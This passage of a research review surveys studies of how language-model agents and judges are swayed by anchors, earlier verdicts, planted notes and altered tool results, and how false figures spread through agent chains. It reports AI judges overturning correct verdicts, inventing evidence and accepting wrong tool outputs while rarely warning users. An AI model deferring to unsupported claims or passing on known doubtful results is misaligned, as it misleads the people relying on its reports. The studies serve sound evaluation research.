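These shifts are small, and part of them may come from the retrospective question being worded differently from the original. Even so, the instruction did not restore the answer the model gave when it had not seen the outcome. This is a reason to distinguish telling an agent to ignore an upstream answer from removing that answer from the prompt.

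### Where an anchor acts inside a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every piece of the text as a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Activation patching tests which activations affect the model's output by copying them from one run into another.

Huang and colleagues used three runs to find where in the model an anchor affects the response. In the first, they recorded the activations for an ordinary anchoring prompt. In the second, they disrupted the relevant input. In the third, they disrupted it again but restored the recorded activations at one place at a time. If restoring an activation brought back the original response, that activation had helped to produce it. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" influenced the response in the early layers and had almost no influence after the middle of the model.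 Huang and colleagues therefore describe anchoring as shallow, and suggest that reasoning helps by diluting the anchor with other information. But they traced only ten questions in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that can reproduce a particular behaviour. They treated the model as a graph of components and the connections between them. The experiment used 100 questions with nine options each, including the right answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. In one question, the right answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine that showed either an anchor or, as a control, a string of Xs of the same length.

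Four models, two from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family, all shifted toward the anchors. To trace the shift, Owusu and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred the right option to the anchor:

m = score of the right option − score of the anchor option

An anchor can lower m without changing the final answer, so this measure also detects a pull too weak to cause a flip. The analysis then had two steps:

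1. For every connection, they estimated how much its activity changed when a number replaced the Xs, and how much that change affected m. This gave a ranking of the connections.
2. They ran the model with the Xs, kept the activity of the top-ranked connections, and replaced everything else with activity from the anchored run. If those connections carried the anchor's influence, m should stay close to its value without the anchor.

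The best method of ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means that even very small circuits recover the whole difference. Ranking whole components never scored above 0.71. Owusu and colleagues conclude that anchoring is better understood through the pathways between components than through a few biased components.

The pathways were mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. One of the four models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Huang and colleagues had studied. The two papers' results are therefore consistent for Llama, but the claim that anchoring is shallow does not extend to Qwen.

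Low and high anchors acted through much the same pathways. The two shared about two thirds of the top 5% of connections, and a circuit found with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. Circuits transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow instructions. For low anchors in Qwen2.5-7B, the base model's own top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the difference in m, while the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. Anyone who weakened anchoring by editing these connections would therefore need to recheck the result after further training.

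All four models had to answer with a single letter. A model that writes out its reasoning can repeat the anchor or argue against it, and its pathways could be different.

### Confidence and accuracy

Earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, as summarised by Owusu and colleagues, suggests that a model's resistance to an anchor depends on its confidence rather than on whether its answer is right. Confidence here means how strongly the model favours its current answer over the alternatives. Models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate.

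If this also holds for handoffs, designers cannot count on the downstream agent to use its own evidence. A reviewer that correctly forecasts 5% growth with low confidence might switch to the analyst's 20%, while one that is highly confident in a wrong forecast would not benefit from a correct analyst. Two reviewers with the same solo accuracy could then have very different harmful and helpful flip rates. Recording both the reviewer's confidence in its solo answer and whether that answer was right would test this.

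### Confirmation bias in a search for a rule

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted Wason's number game to study how models search for evidence. A model is given three numbers that fit a hidden rule. For up to 45 rounds, it then alternates between guessing the rule and proposing another three numbers to test. After each test, it is told whether the numbers fit.

For example, the numbers 79, 43 and 31 are all prime, all positive and in descending order. Suppose the hidden rule is that all three numbers must be positive, but the model guesses that they must be prime. If the model tests 7, 5 and 3, which fit its guess, the answer "yes" does not rule the guess out. If it tests 8, 5 and 3, which do not fit because 8 is not prime, a "yes" shows that the guess is wrong.

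Jhaveri and colleagues measured confirmation bias as the ratio of tests incompatible with the tester's own guess to tests compatible with it, so a lower ratio means more bias. In Wason's original experiment, the people who found the rule at their first announcement averaged 1.79, and the rest averaged 0.24. Across 11 model configurations, each playing 80 games, the ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every configuration mostly tested numbers that fitted its own guess. The configurations found between 6% and 73% of the rules, and those with higher ratios tended to find more.

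That correlation makes it tempting to credit better reasoning with reducing the bias. But Jhaveri and colleagues ran three Qwen3 models both with and without extended thinking, and the comparison points the other way:

| Model | Rules found without thinking | Rules found with thinking | Ratio without thinking | Ratio with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
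| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Thinking helped all three models find more rules, even though their tests became more one-sided. The improvement must have come from something else, perhaps from drawing better conclusions from the same answers. The ratios without thinking may also overstate how often the models tried to disprove their guesses, because a model that misapplies its own guess will sometimes propose incompatible numbers by accident. Thinking should make such mistakes rarer.

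Two prompts borrowed from research on people encouraged more varied tests. With "think in opposites", the model had to take a property of its last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. With "dual goal", it had to find two complementary rules, one for numbers called DAX and one for numbers called MED, so that a failed test of one rule became an example of the other. With these prompts, the six thinking configurations found 56% of the rules on average, up from 42%. The five configurations without thinking rose from 19% to 25% with "think in opposites" but fell to 13% with "dual goal". A prompt that reduces the bias may therefore help only models capable enough to use it.

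Training can also teach a model to think in opposites. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed while thinking this way, then gave it competition mathematics problems from AIME 2025. They told the model whenever its answer was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. It eventually solved 60% of the problems, compared with 33% for the original model. For Qwen3-32B, the rise from 73% to 80% was not statistically significant.

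Preferring compatible tests is reasonable when the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, because a compatible test can then refute the guess, while an incompatible one may give the model no new information. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, for which incompatible tests are more useful.

In this game the model always makes the guess itself, whereas the reviewer receives its hypothesis from someone else. Researchers could give the model a first guess presented as another agent's conclusion, then compare the tests it chooses with those it chooses after making its own guess. That would show whether a model searches more narrowly after receiving a conclusion than after reaching one itself.

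### Models that know the answer and models that have to work it out

The result of an anchoring experiment can depend almost entirely on how much the model already knows. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the median anchoring index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where the model essentially returned the anchor. Telling the model it was in an anchoring experiment did not change the index on general-knowledge questions and slightly increased it on invented quantities. The paper acknowledges that returning the anchor may be rational when it is the only information available. The model did not show the intermediate effect found in people, who move partway toward the anchor even when they know something about the answer.

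An average index can hide this pattern. A score of 0.4 could mean that a model moves 40% of the way toward every anchor, or that it copies the anchor on 40% of questions and ignores it on the rest. In Huang and colleagues' results, the average index is close to the share of anchored questions for most models, for example 0.39 and 38% for Llama-3.1-8B. Copying some anchors and ignoring others would produce this match, but so could other patterns. The distinction matters for chains because an error soon fades if it shrinks by a constant factor at each handoff, but stays the same size if the next agent copies it.

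A reviewer with the company's accounts falls between these extremes. It does not remember next year's growth but can forecast it from the accounts, and how far an anchor moves its forecast may depend on how hard the accounts are to use. Most of the questions above test memory instead. A pilot by Jhang comes closer to the reviewer's task, because it gave GPT-4o mini an irrelevant anchor along with problems about the combined rate in two groups, which the model could calculate. When the model gave several estimates, replacing a low anchor with a high one raised its average answer by 3.3 percentage points, but there were only four problems per condition.

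An irrelevant number also comes without an argument, while the analyst gives reasons for the 20%. The reviewer can check those reasons against the accounts, but they may also persuade it. Because the high and low anchors in these experiments are deliberately wrong, the experiments can show harmful flips but not helpful ones.

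## Experiments on one handoff: judges and tool users shown an earlier verdict

A handoff usually contains somebody's conclusion about the case the next agent has to decide, rather than an unrelated number such as one from a slot machine. In several experiments, researchers showed a model such a conclusion before it scored a text, checked another agent's work or answered a question, then compared the result with what the model did without it. In most of these experiments, the researchers made up the earlier verdict, so they knew whether it was right.

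### A prior score left in the prompt

Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight judges score 20 fixed texts (summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers) using three versions of a prompt. The plain prompt contained the task, the text and the scoring criteria. The revision prompt also described the text as a revision. The prior-score prompt added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a random earlier score below 4 out of 5. The random scores imitated a workflow in which texts that the judge scores at least 4 pass and the rest go back for revision.

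Each judge scored every text 100 times with each prompt at each of four temperatures (the temperature controls how random a model's output is), which makes 192,000 calls. Repeating a call gives a more precise average for that text but no information about other texts, so Kapetanovic and colleagues based their margins of error on the variation among the 20 texts. These are the changes from the plain prompt to the prior-score prompt:

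| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The last judge's change in score is indistinguishable from zero, as are the last two judges' changes in pass rate. Llama-3.1-8B is also the model that Huang and colleagues found anchored on more than a third of their estimation questions, so a model that is susceptible to a number in one task may not be in another. The effect didn't follow model size either, since the smallest of the three Llama models moved most and the middle one least.

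Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three kinds of text. A score that starts near 5 has little room to rise, which might have produced a fall by itself, so Kapetanovic and colleagues also looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text whose plain score averaged between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of these combinations, and the average fall across all 60 was 0.23.

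### Whether the size of the score matters

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether a judge averages the earlier score into its own, which would make its score drop further after seeing 1.0 than after seeing 3.9. They took one piece of creative writing that had shown a strong effect and looked at the probability GPT-4.1 gave each possible first digit of its score. With the plain prompt, it gave 5 a probability of 93% and 4 a probability of 7%. With an earlier score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9 in the prompt, it gave 4 a probability of almost 100%, with almost no difference between the four cases. The average score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision prompt and 4.36 with the prior-score prompt.

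One possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 treated every earlier score as a rejection by a previous judge, because all of the scores were below the pass mark. That would be closer to deferring to a verdict than to adjusting from a number.

However, the pattern is not general. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of it, and the two larger Llama models hardly reacted. On a summary that Kapetanovic and colleagues used for another test, the size of the earlier score did affect GPT-4.1, whose own score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier one.

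The experiment also cannot show how much of the fall came from the score and how much from the rest of the metadata. Unlike the revision prompt, the prior-score prompt has a score, an attempt number and a different layout, and no version put an irrelevant number where the score appeared.

### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues then studied a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. People had labelled 441 cases as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier built on Llama-3-8B had got about half of them right. GPT-4.1 labelled the same cases both with and without being shown an earlier label.

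The classifier was wrong in 222 cases. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of these with the plain prompt, 22.97% when told only that it was reviewing a revision, and 11.26% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. In the 219 cases that the classifier got right, the researchers attached one of the two wrong labels at random, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. It had labelled 167 of these cases correctly on its own, and it switched to the attached wrong label in 17 of them (10.18%).

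Seeing the classifier's real mistakes reduced GPT-4.1's correct answers from 48 to 25, a far larger proportional drop than the random wrong labels caused from the 167 correct answers. This may be partly because the classifier's mistakes were on harder cases. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake in 66% of them even without seeing the classifier's label. Real mistakes are probably also more believable than random ones.

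Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found a similar difference when they altered the web search results given to 14 models. The models adopted plausible wrong answers, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, 68% of the time. They adopted answers borrowed from unrelated questions, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, 13% of the time. Experiments that use random wrong answers may therefore underestimate how often an agent will accept another agent's real errors.

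GPT-4.1 never saw a correct earlier label, so these results can't establish whether the compliance system should pass labels on. Showing it the classifier's labels would lose 23 correct answers among the cases the classifier got wrong. Among the cases the classifier got right, GPT-4.1 made 52 errors on its own. Seeing the right label would have to correct 23 of those errors to offset the loss.

### Judges that can check for themselves

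GPT-4.1 had only the text in front of it, but the judges that Brown and colleagues studied could use tools to check whether another agent had completed its task. They also received the full record of that agent's work. The tasks came from five datasets and covered database work, file organisation, web research, terminal use and repairs to real software. Automatic checks determined the correct verdicts.

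The note about an expert's confident verdict was one sentence in the judge's instructions. The expert's verdict always contradicted the one the judge had reached alone, so it was correct exactly when the judge had been wrong.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% | 62.3% |
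| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. The paper's headline figure of up to 40% comes from Opus 4.7's harmful flip rate, although rates on single datasets went higher. Qwen3-235B lost 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on the database tasks. Sonnet 4.6 lost only 10 of 393 on the software repairs, perhaps because it had done those repairs itself and may favour its own output.

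All four judges were more likely to give up a wrong verdict than a right one after seeing the note. Sonnet was about three times as likely, and GPT-OSS-120B about one and a half times. Some of this difference may arise because judges are less sure of their verdicts on hard cases. The note contradicted every verdict, so it was right only when the judge had been wrong, which was in 24% to 29% of cases. For three of the four judges, the difference was too small to make up for this. They gave up more right verdicts than wrong ones and would have done better to ignore the note.

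### What makes a note persuasive

The experimenters deliberately made the experts confident and authoritative, but a much weaker note also had an effect. When the note's author admitted to having only skimmed the work and thought that it "might not" be complete, judges abandoned 11% of their correct verdicts, averaged across judges and datasets, compared with 31% for the confident expert's note.

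To find out which features mattered, Brown and colleagues changed one at a time, using Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. They gave it failed attempts at a task and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and asked which ones the agent had made. They then showed it a note that named every kind of error on the list. They measured the share of previously unmarked errors that the judge marked after reading the note, so 0% means the note had no effect and 100% means the judge marked everything.

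| Feature | Versions, with the share of remaining errors the judge then marked |
|---|---|
| Framing | Asserts that the errors are present: 46–65%. Asks the judge to check for them: 22–24% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert: 80%. Reviewer: 69%. No source: 62%. Automated checker: 54%. Earlier language-model judge: 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely": 62%. "Likely": 41%. "Appears": 35%. "Might": 22% |
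| Placement | Judge's instructions: 77%. Message after the record: 66%. One to 25 remarks within the record: 34–43% |

A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a meaningless sentence of the same length. Sonnet was therefore responding to the claim, and the source changed how strongly it responded. Nobody had established which errors each agent had made, so the percentages measure influence and may include errors the judge was right to add.

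*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) suggests that a language model defers less to another model than to a person. It tested four models on yes-or-no questions, with prompts saying that up to nine friends, experts or language models had all given the same answer, which was right half the time. On a reading-comprehension test, the models gave the wrong answer 37% of the time when nine experts had given it and 16% when nine language models had. Without any earlier answers, they were wrong on 10% to 12% of the questions, so the other models' answers added about five percentage points and the experts' about 25. When an expert and a language model disagreed and the tested model changed its answer, it moved toward the expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the test.

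*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports a similar ranking when the label describes who wrote the work under review. Judges most favored work labeled as written by experts, followed by other people, language models, and unknown authors. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the label, so they are a poor way to tell whether it affected the verdict.

On four of Brown and colleagues' five datasets, a false note that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a false note that it had succeeded. For the web research tasks, the rates were 53% and 14%. The exception was the software repairs, at 21% and 36%. Brown and colleagues suggest that a false failure note is less likely to sway a judge when a repair has passed a test, as many of these had. In a system that returns rejected work for revision, the pattern on the other four datasets would tend to keep sending good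 work back.

### What judges do before they change their verdict

Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare each harmful flip with the same judge's run without the note and assign it to one of the three patterns mentioned earlier:

- In over-trust, the judge overrides its own right conclusion. One judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database, wrote that it deferred to the expert, and failed the agent.
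- In hallucination, the judge invents evidence or a requirement. One found every file in the right folder, then failed the agent on the theory that the real test would look in a different folder.
- In under-investigation, the judge stops too soon. An agent that should have analysed a database of 300,000 employees had instead made up a table of 12. Without the note, the judge discovered this and scored the work 25 out of 100. After reading that the work was complete, it looked only at the small table and gave 95.

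Over-trust accounted for 75% of harmful flips by Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Sonnet 4.6. The two open models' failures were spread more evenly across the three causes. Three people independently labelled 97 of the flips without seeing the panel's answers. By majority vote, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The panel agreed with them 74% of the time but chose hallucination almost three times as often. Over-trust is therefore well supported as the main cause, but the panel's figures for hallucination are probably too high.

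Yang and colleagues saw something similar in models whose calculation tool returned altered results. In the runs where two Qwen3 reasoning models adopted a wrong result, they noted a conflict in their reasoning 88% and 96% of the time and included the correct value there 73% and 64% of the time. Across all 14 models and both the search and calculation tools, models warned the user in only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a wrong result. In a chain, the next agent would usually receive the final answer without the reasoning, so it would not learn of the doubt.

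The Claude judges, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, flipped more often in runs where they took more turns, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23, whereas the open models flipped less often in longer runs. These correlations do not establish Brown and colleagues' conclusion that telling a judge to look harder would not solve the problem, because the study did not control how many turns a judge took. Evidence that contradicts the note could itself make a run longer. In the database example, the judge found that the migration had succeeded, then ran further checks to try to reconcile this with the expert's claim. Assigning judges a fixed number of turns at random would test whether taking more turns causes more flips.

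### Agents that follow a tool's answer

Much of what an agent reads comes from tools it has called, and a tool may be another model. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked agents to assign each research paper to one of 40 subjects. The agents could consult a graph neural network, which makes predictions from linked items, in this case papers linked by citations. The network could return a predicted subject with a confidence, the probability of a link to another paper, and a score indicating when its prediction was likely to be wrong.

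| Agent's model | Agreement with the graph network |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% |

A still smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, rarely managed to call the tool. The 7B agent could make up to six calls per paper, but 83% of the time it made only one, which retrieved the prediction but not the warning score. Depending on the group of papers, only 17% to 37% of its answers matched those it gave without any tool.

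High agreement does not by itself show over-reliance, because the graph network was much more accurate than the agent alone. The network was right on 30% to 71% of papers, depending on the group, compared with 16% to 42% for the 7B agent. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B followed the network less often, on 53% and 60% of papers, and were less accurate as a result. They got 32% and 36% of papers right, compared with 49% for the network.

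Wang and Vemuri measure the accuracy lost to deference differently, by comparing the agent with a hypothetical one that always chooses the best of three answers: the agent's answer with the network, its answer without tools, and its answer with a list of neighbouring papers' subjects. For papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, the agent was 81% accurate with the list and 71% accurate with the network. The agent that consulted the network had no access to the list, although Wang and Vemuri describe the list as an option it left unused. The hypothetical agent also chooses with hindsight. A simple rule that switched to the list when most neighbours agreed raised accuracy from 71% to 83% for those papers but lowered it for the rest, so overall accuracy fell slightly. Wang and Vemuri estimate that the available signals could recover at most a third of the apparent loss.

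They conclude that stronger models defer more, but almost all the rise occurs between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and both sizes are tiny by current standards. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted wrong results less often, with exceptions for some tools. But in a smaller test with 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each still adopted about half of the plausible wrong answers. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted the wrong answer 33% to 40% of the time.

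Harmful flip rates in Yang and colleagues' main experiment averaged 56% for search, 34% for calculations and 27% for summaries written by another agent. The calculations are the clearest evidence of over-reliance, because the models could solve 85% of the problems themselves and the right answer never changes. The rate was 92% in an additional test where another agent read a long document and reported on it, but this is weaker evidence of over-reliance. The receiving agent never saw the document and had little reason to prefer its own answer, which was right only 40% of the time on questions with four options.

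In six models, the wrong calculation displaced a correct answer 39% of the time when a tool returned it, but only 0.2% of the time when the same output appeared in the user's message. The two rates were similar for search results and summaries. The agents had different tools available in the two conditions, so trust in the source may not explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a test that pastes an upstream answer into a prompt may not predict what happens when an agent requests that answer itself.

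*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received persistently misleading tool feedback with matched agents that received none. The misled agents could do worse, although by the standard from decision theory they should have ignored the feedback.

### Warnings and other instructions

The cheapest remedy is to tell the agent not to rely on the earlier verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, and separately asked for chain-of-thought reasoning that assessed each criterion before giving a verdict. They tested both with GPT-4.1, on one summary and on the compliance cases that the old classifier had got right:

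| Prompt | Summary score without and with metadata | Label accuracy without and with metadata | Correct labels switched to the supplied wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 → 3.82 | 76.3% → 68.5% | 10.2% |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.46 → 3.83 | 68.0% → 62.6% | 13.4% |
| Warning | 4.50 → 4.04 | 74.4% → 74.4% | 4.3% |

Neither the warning nor chain-of-thought narrowed the gap between GPT-4.1's scores for the summary with and without metadata. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer affected GPT-4.1's score, but the metadata still lowered it by 0.46. Chain-of-thought widened the gap because it raised the score without metadata and left the score with metadata unchanged. For the compliance labels, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy, but the result for chain-of-thought was too uncertain to distinguish from that of the ordinary prompt.

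The warning worked less well on the classifier's real mistakes. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of them with the warning and no label, but 22.5% when it also saw the wrong label. That is still twice the 11.3% it corrected when it saw the label without a warning.

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The first, a guard instruction, was one line telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. The second was a prompt that required the judge to cite evidence for every requirement. The third, a "learned skill", was a page of advice on judging, drawn from the judge's past runs. The fourth, a sufficiency gate, was a second pass without tools that overturned any failing verdict that cited no specific failure.

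| Remedy | Harmful flips before and after | Helpful flips before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Guard instruction | 18% → 5% | 30% → 12% |
| Learned skill | 18% → 8% | 30% → 13% |
| Cite evidence | 18% → 16% | 30% → 19% |
| Sufficiency gate | 18% → 16% | 30% → 29% |

Brown and colleagues emphasise that the most effective remedies reduced the rate of helpful flips by more percentage points than the rate of harmful ones, but Sonnet started with about three times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones. In 100 cases like these, the guard instruction would save about 10 correct verdicts and prevent about 5 corrections. That is worthwhile when the note contradicts every verdict, though the result is probably optimistic, because the researchers knew what kind of note they were guarding against when they wrote the instruction.

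Yang and colleagues found the same tension with tools. Telling six models to compare search results with their own knowledge lowered the adoption of wrong answers from 75% to 68%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94% to 91%. Telling them to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption only to 70%, but did not reduce accuracy. For calculations, the same instruction lowered the adoption of wrong answers from 40% to 30%. Marking search results as having low reliability also lowered adoption to 70%, so even an explicit reason for doubt had little effect.

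### Excluding the verdict or calibrating the judge

The two groups studying judges give different advice. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend keeping irrelevant metadata out of the prompt wherever the workflow allows. Brown and colleagues argue for "calibration, not censorship", meaning a judge should see an earlier verdict but accept it only when its own evidence supports it.

Much of the disagreement comes from the different earlier verdicts the studies used. Kapetanovic and colleagues used random scores, which could improve a judgment only by luck, and wrong labels, which could only do harm, so removing them loses nothing. Brown and colleagues used a note that always opposed the judge, so it was right exactly when the judge was wrong. The note could therefore correct some judgments, and removing it would lose those corrections.

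However, the note contained no evidence. Brown and colleagues attribute 29% of helpful flips to deference that happened to be right, 38% to a new reading of evidence the judge already had, and 33% to better investigation. In one case of better investigation, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's list of favourites, and the website blocked access to the list. Without the note, the judge assumed that the claim was true, but with it, the judge found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film was missing. A judge might do the same if the prompt asked it to check again without showing it a verdict. Brown and colleagues did not test such a prompt on these verdicts, so their results do not show that the judge needed to see the note.

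A real upstream verdict would fall between these designs, since it would be neither random nor always opposed to the judge. The better advice depends on how reliable the verdict is. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the judge's, and the judge reacts to a real review as Sonnet did to the note, the guard instruction is better, by the break-even calculation, when the reviewer is right less than about 68% of the time. Above that, the corrections the instruction suppresses outweigh the errors it prevents.

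A judge would do better than under either policy if it could weight the earlier verdict according to its reliability. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compares how much a model's confidence changes after it receives advice with how much an ideal observer's would change under Bayes' rule. The model it tested gave opposing advice about twice the weight it deserved. Applying the same measure to judges would require earlier verdicts of known reliability, some right and some wrong, with that reliability stated in the prompt.

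## Experiments on chains of several agents

In a chain with more than one handoff, an agent that accepts an error passes it to another agent, which may accept it too, correct it, leave it out or build on it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting results about which of these usually happens. In some, an early influence lost much of its strength within two or three handoffs, but in another, most of the false figures that researchers planted at the start were still there at the end.

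### A political judgment passed along three agents

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, by Chun-Yu Hsu, Lun-Wei Ku and Chung-Chi Chen, reports the most carefully controlled of these experiments. The researchers built chains of three agents and asked each agent whether voters should remove a particular politician from office early. The politicians were 31 legislators and one mayor who faced recall votes in Taiwan in 2025. Every agent read the same evidence, drawn from Wikipedia and posts on the politicians' Facebook pages. The second and third agents also received the previous agent's stance, confidence and reason.

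In some chains, the first agent also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of recall. The later agents never saw the comments and had no indication that they existed. For every chain with the comments, the researchers ran a matching chain without them and compared the two at each position. On a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly for), the comments moved the first agent's stance by +0.171, the second's by +0.105 and the third's by +0.078, a shift 54% smaller than the first agent's. First agents averaged −0.18 without the comments, so reading them brought that average close to neutral.

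The experiments chained GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six orders, and also used three chains made of copies of one model. The first agent's stance shifted by 0.28 when it was Claude, 0.17 when it was GPT and 0.07 when it was Gemini. The order and mix of models had no detectable effect on how the shift faded afterwards, although 32 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The later agents' stances were 0.032 further toward recall when all three agents could read the comments than when only the first could.

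The averaging models predict that each handoff multiplies the shift by a constant factor. A factor of 0.675 would take the shift from +0.171 for the first agent to +0.078 for the third, and would give +0.115 for the second, close to the measured +0.105. The three measured shifts also fit a curve that levels off at about +0.06. With a constant factor, the shift would fall to 0.005 by the tenth agent, less than a tenth of that level, so longer chains would show which pattern holds. Comments against recall produced shifts of −0.066, −0.058 and −0.047, a slower decline, but the first of these was not statistically significant.

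### What the later agents did with the message

Like the anchoring index, an average shift can combine cases where agents copy the earlier answer with cases where they ignore it. The researchers also asked each model for its stance on every case using only the official evidence (its solo stance). In chains where only the first agent read pro-recall comments, agents received a stance that differed from their solo stance in 366 of the 576 handoffs. They repeated the stance they received in 58% of these 366 handoffs. On average, agents moved 24% of the way from the stance they received toward their solo stance.

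In these handoffs, as reported earlier, agents repeated the stance they received 76% of the time when it came from a copy of the same model and 53% of the time when it came from a different model. Of the agents that received a different model's stance, another 22% gave exactly the stance they gave when working alone, 20% gave one between the two, and 4% gave one outside that range. If most agents copy an influence and some drop it, it will fade on average but reach the end of some chains at full strength.

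The average distance between the two stances was nearly the same in both groups, so copies having less to disagree about does not explain the difference between 76% and 53%. Chance may explain part of it, because the experiment used one random seed. If a model's only solo run happened to give an unusual stance, two later copies would tend to agree with each other and disagree with that run.

To find out which part of the message carried the influence, the researchers reran the chains with some of it missing. They measured how far the second and third agents ended up from their solo stances:

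| What the agent received | Average distance from its solo stance |
|---|---|
| Stance, confidence and reason | +0.097 |
| Stance and confidence | +0.021 |
| Reason only | +0.067 |

These distances have a different baseline from the shifts of +0.105 and +0.078, because the researchers did not run matching chains without comments for the shortened messages. Within the table, a stance alone had little effect, while a rationale alone kept about two thirds of the effect of the full message.

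Removing the number from a message does not necessarily hide the answer, because a reason can state the conclusion in words ("voters should remove this legislator"). This problem also affects other tests of masking. Every version of the message also told the agent to treat it as reference only and to form its own judgment from the evidence. A stance given with no reasons might have had more influence if the message had not included that advice. The results therefore do not establish that agents respond to arguments rather than answers.

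The first agents' rationales rarely repeated the comments' arguments either. A GPT-4.1 judge found a specific claim from the comments in only 4.9% of them. The first agents whose rationales contained no such claim still moved by +0.147. Their rationales were more negative in tone than those given without the comments, so tone may be part of what passed down the chain.

Whether voters should recall a politician has no correct answer, so this experiment can measure influence but not error. A shift toward recall could have been an improvement. The researchers also did not test whether agents were returning to the evidence about each politician or to the answer their model usually gives about recalls.

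### A false figure in a financial report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied errors that have a definite correction. In their chain of four agents, a researcher copied figures from a company's official filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each agent after the researcher received only the previous agent's text.

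Singh and Pawar took 140 questions about American companies' filings from the FinanceBench question set. After the researcher finished, a program changed two or three numbers per question, 346 in total. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

In one illustration, a researcher's note gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure was $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3%. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer has no filings to consult, finds the report consistent and approves it. By then, someone who corrected the original number would also have to recalculate the growth rate and delete the explanation.

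Singh and Pawar describe the error as passing through four states. It starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. To see how hard it was to detect in each state, they had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims in every agent's output without seeing the filings, and they used a program to compare the numbers in each output with reference values.

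| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

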